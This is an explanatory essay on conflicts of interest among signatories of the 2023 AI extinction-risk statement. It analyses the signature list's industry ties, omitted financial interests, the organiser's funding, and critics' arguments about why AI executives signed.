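# Conflicts of interest among signatories of the 2023 AI extinction-risk statement, and whether industry affiliation should bar signing

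## The 2023 statement and what counts as a conflict of interest

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning about artificial intelligence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories that day. They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, also signed.

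People building AI had signed a statement that it might end humanity, and an argument began at once about how to take them. Critics said the statement served the companies, either as advertising or as groundwork for rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Defenders pointed to the professors who had also signed. The dispute raises the more general question of whether someone with money at stake should sign a public judgement of this kind at all, and what readers ought to know about a signatory who does. People in medicine, in particular, have argued over this for decades.

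### One sentence and its signatures

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea of a single-sentence statement. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that human extinction had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. A short text gives a nervous signatory little to object to. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and about what to do, and that a long list of proposed interventions would have diluted the message.

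He had in mind the contrast with the pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published in March 2023. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Few people at the leading laboratories signed it, and Altman complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The extinction statement did not ask anyone to stop anything. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Meyer (2023) thought this was much of its appeal to executives, because the statement played up the power of their technology and left their future options open.

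The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) explained its reasons for the *Statement on AI Risk* in a preamble. It said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might make this easier. CAIS also hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared the concern. The phrase fits here in its game-theory sense, which requires each person to know that the others share the view, and to know that the others know this too.

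The text went first to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, and from there reached several of the large laboratories, where some employees signed. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) verified signatories "through email confirmation or personal contact", according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This procedure can confirm that the named person signed, but not what they own or who pays them.

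The published list gives each signatory's job title and institution, along with one of two tags, "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". The tags sort people roughly by field and don't indicate whether they are independent of the industry. CAIS put Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who both head AI companies, among the AI Scientists. The Other Notable Figures include Altman, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, and Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor emeritus and Turing Award winner. Readers looking for financial ties have to rely on the listed job titles and institutions.

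### What the term means

In medical ethics, a conflict of interest exists where a professional's judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or a study's soundness, "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one, such as money. The Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson set out this definition in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1993), where he complained that people had been regulating conflicts of interest without properly analysing them. His definition is narrower and more useful than the everyday sense, in which calling someone "conflicted" often sounds like calling them dishonest.

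Sixteen years later, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, drew on Thompson's work in *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009). The committee changed his definition in two ways. It replaced his wording that judgement "tends to be" influenced with a reference to circumstances that create a risk of influence, and it extended the definition from judgements to "judgment or actions". The first change removes any suggestion that the influence must occur. The second matters for open letters because signing one is an action as well as an expression of opinion.

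The primary interest depends on the activity's purpose. In research it is the integrity of the findings, and in medical care it is the patient's welfare. A secondary interest is usually respectable and becomes objectionable only when it outweighs the primary one. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the committee's chapter on definitions, counts professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends or students as secondary interests, along with money. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and therefore to regulate fairly, and the committee said explicitly that it did not think money more corrupting than the others. A professor whose reputation rises with public alarm about AI also has a secondary interest. The researchers Krueger described had one too, but theirs gave them a reason to stay silent.

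A conflict of interest is a fact about someone's position, while bias is a fact about how they judged. *Conflicts of Interest (COI)*, a US government teaching text from the Office of Research Integrity, states, "The conflict lies in the situation." A chief executive with a large shareholding has a conflict when asked whether the company's product is dangerous, even if the answer is scrupulously honest. Pointing out a conflict therefore does not accuse anyone of insincerity, and cannot be rebutted by showing that they were sincere.

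The committee considered two common replies from people accused of a conflict of interest. The first is that money would never sway them. That may be true, but outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and a serious attempt would be intolerably intrusive. The accused may not know their own motives either. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) draws on psychological studies to argue that many such influences are unconscious and that people supply their reasons afterwards. The second reply is that others should judge what they said and ignore their finances. The committee answered that most people affected by a professional judgement cannot assess it, and that those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. This answer is especially strong for a warning about extinction, because nobody would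 be left to check the forecast if it came true.

A conflict of interest lowers the weight a reader should give to someone's word, but it doesn't make a true claim false or weaken an argument the reader can test without relying on that person.

Many codes also separate an actual conflict from an apparent one. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quoted Thompson's definition and suggested that academic researchers may have to turn down otherwise acceptable ties to industry to avoid "even the perception" of a conflict. Guidance from the international standards body ISO, *Conflict of interest in organizations*, still has organisations assess "actual, apparent and potential" conflicts. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, rejects the distinction because it makes a conflict look unreal until somebody has acted on it, and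 by then the offence is a different and worse one, such as misconduct or bribery. He also fears that a loose idea of appearances lets uninformed people cast suspicion on proper conduct.

Thompson's usage seems to suit the extinction statement better. A laboratory head who owns shares in the company has an actual conflict whenever readers rely on that person's judgement of its technology, whether or not the shares influence it. A professor wrongly believed to be on OpenAI's payroll has no conflict, and the false belief just needs to be corrected.

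Thompson also asks that a charge of conflict rest on past experience with similar cases. Medicine is an imperfect guide here, because the standard worry there is that a company's money biases a researcher in favor of the company's drug. The extinction statement warns that the product is dangerous, so the critics have to show that an alarming claim can also be profitable.

Conflicts of interest also vary in severity, which Thompson and the committee assess using the same six factors. The likelihood of undue influence rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion. The seriousness of the harm depends on the value of the primary interest, how far the consequences reach, and whether anyone holds the person to account. A founder with a large stake scores high on the first two factors, and a summer intern scores low. Discretion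 is harder to judge. The lead investigator of a drug trial makes many small decisions, any of which money could influence, whereas a signatory only decides whether to sign a sentence that somebody else drafted. However, no independent colleague reviews that decision, and the sentence concerns human survival.

### Remedies, from mild to severe

Thompson groups the remedies into disclosure, management and prohibition, and argues that more severe conflicts should have more rigorous remedies. Prohibition comes in degrees. For open letters, it helps to distinguish recusal, where a person withdraws from one judgement or vote, from a bar, which excludes everyone with a given interest.

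Disclosure is the mildest response to a conflict of interest. It means publishing a person's relevant interests beside the judgement, and Thompson holds that it should tell the people affected what they would want to know to gauge how severe the conflict is. By that standard an affiliation line is a partial disclosure, since "CEO" reveals a close relationship and considerable power but not the size of any shareholding. The Institute of Medicine (IOM) called disclosure "a critical but limited first step", because readers often cannot tell what a disclosed tie means, or have no alternative if it troubles them. *Presentation to the IOM Committee on Conflict of Interest*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, warned more bluntly that disclosure used alone "can amount to an evasion of responsibility", since it leaves the reader to work out how a $50,000 stake in a drug company affects an author's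 opinion.

Managing a conflict of interest lets the person take part but changes the circumstances. The person might sell the shares or put them in a blind trust, or take part only where nobody else has the expertise, under independent oversight. Thompson adds that without sustained oversight, management "turns into simply permitting". Hinton did something similar when he chose to leave Google in May 2023, which he said would let him speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Resigning ends the employment but does not by itself dispose of any shares.

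Recusal goes further than disclosure. For example, a member of a panel that writes treatment guidelines may keep the seat but sit out the vote on a topic in which they have a financial interest. A bar would keep that person off the panel altogether. Thompson gives the example of a rule that a drug maker's employees may not serve on a committee writing guidelines that cover its drug. Even a bar requires some disclosure, at least to whoever runs the committee, so that they know whom to exclude.

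Institutions also have to choose a default position on relationships that might create a conflict. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Outcomes Research Teams (PORTS)* (1991) described two models. One presumes against any such relationship unless somebody can demonstrate enough social benefit to justify it. The other presumes in favour of these relationships and relies on disclosure and review. Outside medicine, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, advises governments that their aim should be to protect the integrity of officials' decisions, rather than simply to prohibit officials' private interests.

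Not all of this applies to a one-sentence statement. Signatories have no vote to sit out, so for them recusal means not signing. Recusal would have a separate use only at the drafting stage, if company employees stayed out of the drafting and then signed what others had written. There is also good reason to be strict about who writes a treatment guideline, because it can set the terms on which insurers pay for care. A signature on an open letter doesn't directly decide anything, so how strict to be with signatories depends on what readers are supposed to do with the signature.

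### Testimony, advocacy or signal

CAIS presents the signatures as expert testimony in its own publicity. Its press release, headlined "Top AI Scientists Warn", lists Turing Awards, standard textbooks and citation rankings, which are relevant only if the public should believe the claim partly because of who is making it. The release also describes the coalition as "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems. If signing is expert testimony, a signatory's relationship to readers is roughly that of a doctor to a patient, because readers cannot check the claim and have to rely on the signatory's judgement. The primary interest is then an accurate account of the danger, and a salary or shares from an AI company count as a secondary interest in the full sense of Thompson's definition.

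Yet the sentence is weak testimony. It gives no probability or date, and it combines a factual claim, that AI poses some risk of extinction, with a claim about what the world's priorities should be. Training in machine learning is relevant to the factual claim, but on the question of priorities a computer scientist has no obvious advantage over McKibben or Laurence Tribe, the constitutional lawyer who also signed.

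The word "should" in the statement suggests advocacy. CAIS names advocacy as part of its mission, and its release calls for global action. Nobody expects people who petition a government to be disinterested. Tenants sign petitions for rent control, and farmers sign them for subsidies, because they stand to gain. Readers don't rely on petitioners to be neutral, so petitioners have no duty of impartial judgement that a private interest could compromise, but they do have a duty to be open about who they are.

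Some signatories, however, have duties that come with their jobs. Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, is on the list, and a legislator still has a duty to the public when signing a petition. Chief executives are a more awkward case because the company's interest is itself one of their primary interests. An executive who signs a text because it helps the company is doing the job, and the signature is a form of lobbying, which does harm when readers mistake it for testimony. An executive who believes that the public good requires a warning against the company's interest has what the National Academies chapter calls a conflict of obligation, in which two legitimate duties cannot both be met.

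The stated aim of creating common knowledge suggests a third account, in which signing is a coordinated signal. Hendrycks described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private, and said that even within the field people wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". A taboo of the kind Krueger described can survive for years among people who mostly disagree with it, as long as each of them thinks the others accept it. A public list of names ends the taboo by showing that each signatory takes the risk seriously and is willing to be seen doing so. On this account, the names of the company heads are among the most informative, and leaving them off would have told the public less about what the industry believed.

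A conflict of interest can still do damage here, but to a different duty, which is to sign sincerely. The statement is a reliable signal only to the extent that its signatories believe it. An executive who signed without believing the sentence, because signing looked responsible or profitable, would have inflated the count of people who believe it, and confirming the signature by email would not have caught this.

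These acts are hard to keep apart because people may use the list for a different purpose than the signatories had in signing it. In a later review attached to *Statement on AI Extinction*, the online forum post announcing the statement, one co-signatory described showing a slide of selected signatories in talks to charities, business leaders and government officials. The list was compiled to show who is worried, but an audience can easily take such a slide as evidence that the worry is justified.

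Suppose a scientist who owns shares in the AI company she works for is considering signing the statement. She might sign as a witness, telling people who cannot check that, from what she knows of these systems, the danger is real. They are relying on her judgement, so her shares matter and she has good reason to declare them. She might instead sign as a citizen, asking her government to take a problem seriously, as a schoolteacher might. Nobody needs her to be neutral for that, so her shares do not compromise any duty.

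Her beliefs and finances are the same in both cases. Readers can tell which case applies only from what CAIS prints under her name, and "Research Scientist" at a well-known laboratory, beside the tag "AI Scientists", presents her as a witness, whatever she intended. She could ask to be listed without her employer, but that would remove the list's only disclosure of her interests.

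## What the signature list shows about ties to AI companies

The signature list is public, so anyone can check what share of the signatories come from AI companies. The result depends on which version of the page they read, how far down the list they count, and what they consider an AI company.

Two coding rules give a lower and a higher count of signatories with ties to AI companies. The strict rule counts people whose affiliation line names a current job or board seat at a company that trains large AI models, or at its parent or subsidiary. The qualifying companies on the list are Google and the rest of Alphabet, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, xAI, Inflection AI, Stability AI, ByteDance and SenseTime. The rule includes people who also hold a post elsewhere, such as the computer scientist Samuel Bowman ("NYU and Anthropic") and Adam D'Angelo, who signed as both chief executive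 of Quora and a board member of OpenAI. The broad rule adds smaller firms whose main business is AI, such as Conjecture and Silo AI. Neither rule counts nonprofits, companies that only use AI in other products, or people who have left a qualifying company, such as the retired Google engineer Rob Pike.

| Copy of the list | Names | Strict rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2023, full list | 376 | 68 (18%) | about 75 (20%) |
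| 2024, names shown before "Show More" | 190 | 48 (25%) | 51 (27%) |
| October 2024, apparently the full list | 689 | 149 (22%) | about 170 (25%) |
| January 2026, top of the list | 50 | 20 (40%) | 20 (40%) |

The oldest copy of the list dates from the day after the Center for AI Safety published the statement. It has 376 names, which is consistent with the launch figure of more than 350 in IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). Another coder might classify a few borderline firms differently, which would mainly affect the results under the broad rule.

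At least three-quarters of the signatories have no AI company in their affiliation line, under either rule and in both full copies. Defenders of the statement who say most signatories are not from the industry are right.

Critics have a reason for their different impression, though. The page hides most names behind a "Show More" button, and the names above it are not a random sample. The Center for AI Safety put its best-known signatories first, and many of them run AI companies or do research at them. In the 2024 copy, 20 of the first 49 people had a company post, against 28 of the next 141. Someone who reads only the top of the page sees about twice the industry share of the full list. The center's launch press release also puts the "CEOs of top AI labs" first in its list of notable signatories, before the textbook authors and Turing Award winners.

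Industry ties were more common among signatories tagged "AI Scientists". In the copy of 31 May 2023, about 160 people have that tag, and 53 of them, a third, worked for large developers. Among the "Other Notable Figures" the share was about 7%. For readers who treat the signatures as expert testimony, the share among AI scientists is probably more relevant than the 18% for the whole list, because a philosopher or a retired diplomat adds little to the technical case.

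Removing every company signatory from the 2023 copy would leave 308 names. About 110 of those have the AI Scientists tag, including Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The statement would therefore still have expert support without the company names. But it would lose most of the signatories who had worked directly on the largest unreleased models, and people outside the companies can't easily replace their knowledge.

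### Who the company signatories are

Google and its sister companies accounted for 86 of the 149 company signatories on the October 2024 list. OpenAI had 30, Anthropic 15, Microsoft seven and the other firms 11 in total. The company share rose over time. Between the two full copies, the list grew by 313 names and the number of company signatories grew by 81, about 26% of the total increase.

CAIS pointed out at launch that Meta's leaders had not signed the statement, and nobody on the 31 May copy of the list gave Meta as an employer. The later list includes two Meta employees, one of them a research scientist at Meta AI. Employees could evidently sign even though their company's leaders had not, which is some evidence against treating every employee's signature as the company's position.

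Most of the 68 company signatories in May 2023 were research scientists, engineers and team leads, some of whom worked on making AI systems safe. Five were chief executives of AI developers: Altman, Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. D'Angelo was chief executive of Quora and counts only because he sat on OpenAI's board. Several others had founded their companies or held senior posts. A research engineer at Google DeepMind has a much milder conflict than the founder of a start-up, but both count equally in a single percentage.

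These figures don't measure how common worry about extinction was inside the companies. CAIS first approached people it knew or wanted, others came forward later, and the page doesn't list who declined. We can't compare 15 signatures from a small company with 86 from a very large one without knowing how many employees saw the text and how many felt free to sign it.

### Interests that the affiliation lines left out

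The sign-up form on the 2024 copy of the page had fields for a name, work email address, title and affiliation, and a box for AI scientists to tick. It had no fields for shares, consulting work, grants or former employers, so a signatory could fill it in honestly without disclosing their largest interest.

Jaan Tallinn signed as "Co-Founder of Skype", which was true but gave readers almost no information about his position in AI. Anthropic had announced that he led its first major funding round, the Series A. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who signed as co-founder and chief executive of the software company Asana, took part in the same round. It raised $124 million, according to a history of the company on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Tallinn also invested in the next round, of $580 million.

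Neither man counts under the strict or the broad rule. Yet a lead investor in a company's founding round may well have a larger stake in its success than most of the employees who signed with "Anthropic" under their names. Press coverage repeated the sparse description. The Independent listed "the co-founder of Skype" among the signatories, next to the founders of Anthropic, without mentioning the connection between them.

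Anthropic had itself made the investments public, but the list didn't refer to them. The difference between this omission and concealment matters because the list also didn't refer to the main interests of several other signatories, which were on record elsewhere.

Scott Aaronson signed as a professor of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. He was then on leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, as he had announced on his blog in June 2022. The omission of OpenAI is odd because other signatories listed both a university and a company. Elad Hazan is listed under Princeton and Google DeepMind, and Roger Grosse under the University of Toronto and Anthropic. Aaronson belongs in the same group, but a count based on the printed affiliations would class him as an independent academic.

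Holden Karnofsky signed as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that supports work on AI risk. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who also signed, and he had disclosed the marriage on his blog. A form that asks only for a title and an affiliation would not reveal this family interest.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who signed as a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, was also chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Because Mobileye's business is built on AI, the broad rule would count him if his signature line mentioned that job. His conflict looks weaker than the others because Mobileye sells a specialised product, and it isn't obvious that public alarm about human extinction would help or hurt its sales.

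Hinton's case differs because his connection to Google had just ended. He had worked there for about ten years and left only that month, but the list gives just his emeritus professorship at Toronto. That description was accurate at the time, but it omits both his long employment at Google and his decision to leave. That decision arguably makes him a more credible witness.

Altman's listing as "CEO, OpenAI" may suggest too much, since most readers would assume he had a large shareholding. Two weeks before the statement came out, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had no equity in the company and was paid enough to cover his health insurance. OpenAI later said in a description of its corporate structure that he held no equity directly, but had an indirect interest through a small investment in OpenAI by a fund of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In September 2024 Reuters reported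 that OpenAI was discussing giving him a direct stake as part of a restructuring.

Altman's indirect interest existed when he signed, and he had left it out of his short answer to the senators. It was small compared with what a founder would normally own. The possible stake came up later, and it would be unfair to count it as an interest he held in May 2023, although someone running a fast-growing company might reasonably expect to be offered shares one day. Altman also had interests other than shares, since his standing and influence rose with OpenAI's.

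The known omissions hardly change the proportions. Adding Tallinn, Moskovitz, Aaronson and Karnofsky to the 68 company signatories of May 2023 gives 72, or 19% of the list instead of 18%. The omissions matter because two of these four people had invested in a leading AI company and a third was helping to direct one of the field's main sources of grants.

The figure of 68 is also a minimum. The cases above are known because the people are prominent and somebody published the details. Nobody has checked the several hundred professors on the list for consulting contracts, research gifts or shares in start-ups, and a thorough search would almost certainly find some.

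A search for company ties would miss the five people from Open Philanthropy on the October 2024 list, and others from nonprofits that exist solely to reduce risks from AI. Those jobs give them no stake in an AI company's sales, but their organisations attract more money and attention when the public takes the risk of extinction seriously. This secondary interest favours the warning quite directly, whereas it takes some argument to show that a company's does. These signatories can fairly be called independent of industry, but "independent" would be misleading if it implied that they had nothing to gain.

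### Changes after May 2023

Some of the company ties on today's list did not exist when CAIS published the statement. Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu are listed as co-founders of xAI, the AI company Elon Musk launched in July 2023. Neither man is on the copy of the list from 31 May 2023, so they added their names later, as founders of a new AI company. They were not original signatories whose affiliations CAIS updated when they changed jobs.

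Bill Gates also signed after 31 May. His entry lists "Gates Ventures", his private office, and doesn't mention Microsoft. He co-founded Microsoft and kept shares in it after he left its board in 2020. By the time he signed, Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI. Most readers probably knew that he had co-founded the company, but fewer will have known that he was still a shareholder.

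The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has revised at least one entry. Audrey Tang signed as Taiwan's "Minister of Digital Affairs", but later copies of the list give the name of a website instead. Most of the prominent entries have not changed. In January 2026 the CAIS page still listed Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist and Mira Murati as its chief technology officer, though both had left in 2024 and started their own AI companies. It also still listed Mustafa Suleyman at Inflection AI, two years after he had moved to Microsoft, and Emad Mostaque as the head of Stability AI.

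These four were company signatories in 2023, so their old entries correctly show their interests when they signed. The entry for an academic who later joined a company is easier to misread. Anca Dragan is listed as an associate professor at Berkeley, her position when the statement launched, but she went to Google DeepMind in 2024 to lead its work on AI safety. A visitor to the page in 2026 would take her for an industry outsider, which is correct for judging what might have influenced her signature but wrong about her current interests.

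The page does not give signing dates. Some entries describe people as they were in May 2023, others describe people who signed later, and at least one has been updated, but the page does not mark which are which. Anyone using the list as evidence about conflicts of interest has to choose a date and look up each person's affiliations at that time.

### The organiser's own interests

CAIS drafted the final text, chose whom to approach and decided whose names went at the top, so its interests matter more than an ordinary signatory's.

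The media company Pirate Wires (2024) put Open Philanthropy's total funding for CAIS at around $10 million. That figure dates from July 2024 and isn't broken down by year, so it's unclear how much of the money came before the statement. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic, signed the statement that CAIS organised, as did Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive.

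The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was a second donor in a similar position. It paid CAIS $6.5 million between May and September 2022, according to a court filing by FTX's bankruptcy lawyers. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had led Anthropic's $580 million funding round. FTX collapsed in November 2022, so he had no leverage over CAIS by the time of the statement.

The overlap between CAIS's donors and an AI company's investors means that CAIS was less distant from the industry than its nonprofit status might suggest, and CAIS described its mission in its press release without naming its donors. But nobody has produced evidence that a donor had any say in the wording, and the idea for a one-sentence statement came from Krueger, an academic. Rich people who feared advanced AI gave to charities that warned about it and also invested in a company that promised to build it carefully, and both decisions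 could follow from the same belief.

Hendrycks took on his best-known industry roles after the statement. In 2023 he became safety adviser to xAI for $1 a year and no equity, terms he said were meant to avoid conflicts of interest. According to Time's profile *Dan Hendrycks*, the recruitment began when he emailed Babuschkin to ask how the new company intended to approach safety. CAIS had earlier warned in its newsletter that a Musk company would increase competition between developers and leave less time for safety, and Hendrycks told Time he still thought so. He said he would rather advise xAI on safety than not, given how large it was likely to become.

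The $1 salary addresses the concern about money, but not about access to a powerful employer or the prestige of the position, and people can grow loyal to an organisation that pays them nothing. Still, Hendrycks could hardly have been influenced in May 2023 by a job at a company that had not yet launched, unless he was already hoping for one, and there is no evidence of that.

A more serious dispute arose in July 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety requirements, including third-party audits, for developers of the largest AI models. CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill and helped write it, and Hendrycks spoke for it before a state committee. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing and securing AI systems and launched publicly on 16 July, while the bill was still before the legislature. Critics soon suggested that he stood to profit from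 a market the bill would create.

Hendrycks replied that the bill called for audits like an accounting firm's, which would check whether a company had done what it said, not whether its testing was good enough. He said Gray Swan had no plans to offer such audits. In an article on 19 July, Pirate Wires rejected this defence, arguing that an accounting firm would need test results to audit and that a Gray Swan product could supply them. It also pointed out that the lobbying arm's own policy counsel had described its role as technical advice, with final decisions left to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, and his staff.

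On 25 July Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said he did so "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and that its products would not be designed to meet the bill's audit requirements (Gray Swan 2024). Astral Codex Ten's blog post *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* estimates that the equity he gave up was worth about $20 million. The real figure could be quite different, because the post strongly supports him and the shares were in a very young private company.

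The word "appearance" seems too weak. Hendrycks owned part of a company selling AI safety tools while he promoted a law that might raise demand for them, and by Thompson's definition this was an actual conflict, however sincere he was. The disagreement over types of audit matters to how severe the conflict was, because it affects how much Gray Swan could have earned from the bill. Nobody will find out how much, since Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Hendrycks chose one of the stronger remedies available to him within ten days of the launch, though only after critics had raised the matter in public.

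The episode has little bearing on why Hendrycks organised the extinction statement more than a year earlier, but it is better evidence about how he handles a conflict of interest once he has one. Pirate Wires says Gray Swan was developing its products in private while he was working on the bill, which places that work well after May 2023.

In November 2024 Dan Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models, again without equity. He said the job paid $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. An international AI conference in Singapore still introduced him as xAI's safety adviser in April 2025 (SCAI, *Dan Hendrycks*, 2025). In January 2026 his entry on the extinction statement's page read "Executive Director, Center for AI Safety" and mentioned neither company.

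CAIS has since publicly attacked Anthropic, one of the companies whose leaders helped make its 2023 statement famous. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, CAIS announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. An organisation that was simply a front for Anthropic's investors would be unlikely to do this. But the announcement came three and a half years after the 2023 statement, so it doesn't prove much about CAIS at that time, and CAIS's director had been advising one of Anthropic's competitors until at least 2025. The new statement's form asks signatories for a title and an affiliation, as the old one did.

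## Arguments about why executives signed

The signature list doesn't include the signatories' reasons for signing, but critics soon suggested motives for the company heads. Various critics argued that these executives wanted to advertise their products, bring in rules that would shut out rivals, distract the public from harm their products were already doing, or look responsible without giving anything up.

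Few critics called the executives liars. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark that he thought most signatories were "genuinely concerned" about extinction, but that market forces had almost certainly played a part. In *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, an Atlantic article that collected most of the charges, Wong (2023) also accepted that some signatories seemed to believe the statement.

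A company can profit from a warning that its chief executive gave for honest reasons, so the profit alone doesn't prove a motive. Testing an accusation about motive requires working out what the companies would do only if it were true.

### Advertising the product's power

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Wong that talk of extinction makes the product seem "so powerful it might eliminate humanity". Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had made a similar argument in March 2023, two months before the statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quotes his column, in which he wrote that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI ...".

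Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted Merchant's explanation of why warning that a product might kill people could help sell it. Merchant said OpenAI depended on contracts with large companies, and had to convince them that they would not survive the coming upheaval unless they adopted its technology. Calo likewise distinguished the long-term fear that AI will threaten humanity from the fear that drives sales, which is of being left behind by competitors who use it. He thought this second fear worked on governments as well, since a country that believes AI is immensely powerful will not want China to develop it first.

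If advertising were the motive, we would expect executives to issue warnings mostly around product launches and fundraising, and to dwell on what future systems might do while saying little about the faults customers face today. Some of Altman's statements fit this quite well. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* read his description of the transition to superintelligence as perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in history as a sales pitch. Three years after the statement, Newport's guest essay in the New York Times, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, added two possible audiences: investors in the companies' coming share offerings, and engineers from a Silicon Valley culture that takes such fears seriously.

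Newport also asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might soon burst into flames and that it could do nothing to prevent this. He meant to show how strange the AI companies' behaviour is, but the comparison also weakens the advertising theory, because danger doesn't usually help sales. The comparison is inexact, because a truck fire is a defect, whereas the ability that might make an AI system dangerous is also what customers are paying for.

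Advertising a product as dangerous can also alarm governments. According to Newport, the US government put two new Anthropic models on an export-control list in 2026, citing national security, after the company had spent months stressing how dangerous that kind of model could be. Anthropic had to disable access for a time. Advertising alone seems a weak reason to sign a warning about extinction when there were safer ways to call a product powerful, though perhaps nobody foresaw such export controls in 2023, and the publicity was probably welcome then.

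### Rules that would keep rivals out

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, explained the executives' behaviour with the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Yandle's 1983 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* observed that people often look for relief "through the protections regulation can provide", as London's weavers did when they got a rule about cloth into the Magna Carta. The title refers to laws against selling liquor on Sundays. Baptists support such a law on moral grounds, which makes it respectable, and bootleggers support it because they make money when the legal shops close.

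Andreessen thought that the large AI companies were the "bootleggers", who support regulation because they would profit from it. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," he said on a podcast, as Fortune (2023) reported that July. In such a market, a firm needs many lawyers and policy staff before it can sell anything, which a company the size of Google can afford but a ten-person start-up cannot. His firm declined to say which big companies he had in mind.

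Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023. Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* reported that in October of that year LeCun wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. He feared for open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, made the same charge that week without naming anyone. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", and so they were creating fear of extinction. According to Business Insider, he was particularly worried that this fear would lead to licensing of AI, which could crush innovation.

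NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* carried Hassabis's reply to LeCun from a television interview. Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and said governments had three kinds of risk to think about: near-term harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by bad actors, and later loss of control over much more capable systems. He wanted the discussion to start well before "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". This is a reasonable case for regulating early, but it doesn't address LeCun's complaint about who could afford to comply with the rules.

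Hinton replied to Ng that his departure from Google to speak freely was "a datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory", according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). He was right that the fear did not come solely from corporate lobbying. But Yandle's model requires sincere Baptists, and Hinton fits that role well. LeCun told him as much, writing that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open models. Hinton's sincerity therefore doesn't show whether Altman was sincere. One person can also be both Baptist and bootlegger. The libertarian magazine Reason suggested that Altman's appeal for regulation might well be both altruistic and profitable.

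Critics have used "capture" for two different plans. Andreessen, LeCun and Ng expected the companies to seek strict rules that small and open developers could not meet. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, told Wong that the calls for a new AI agency were "an attempt at regulatory sabotage", because the companies would hollow the agency out and leave the rules weak. If a critic counts both strict rules and weak ones as proof of capture, nothing the companies do could clear them.

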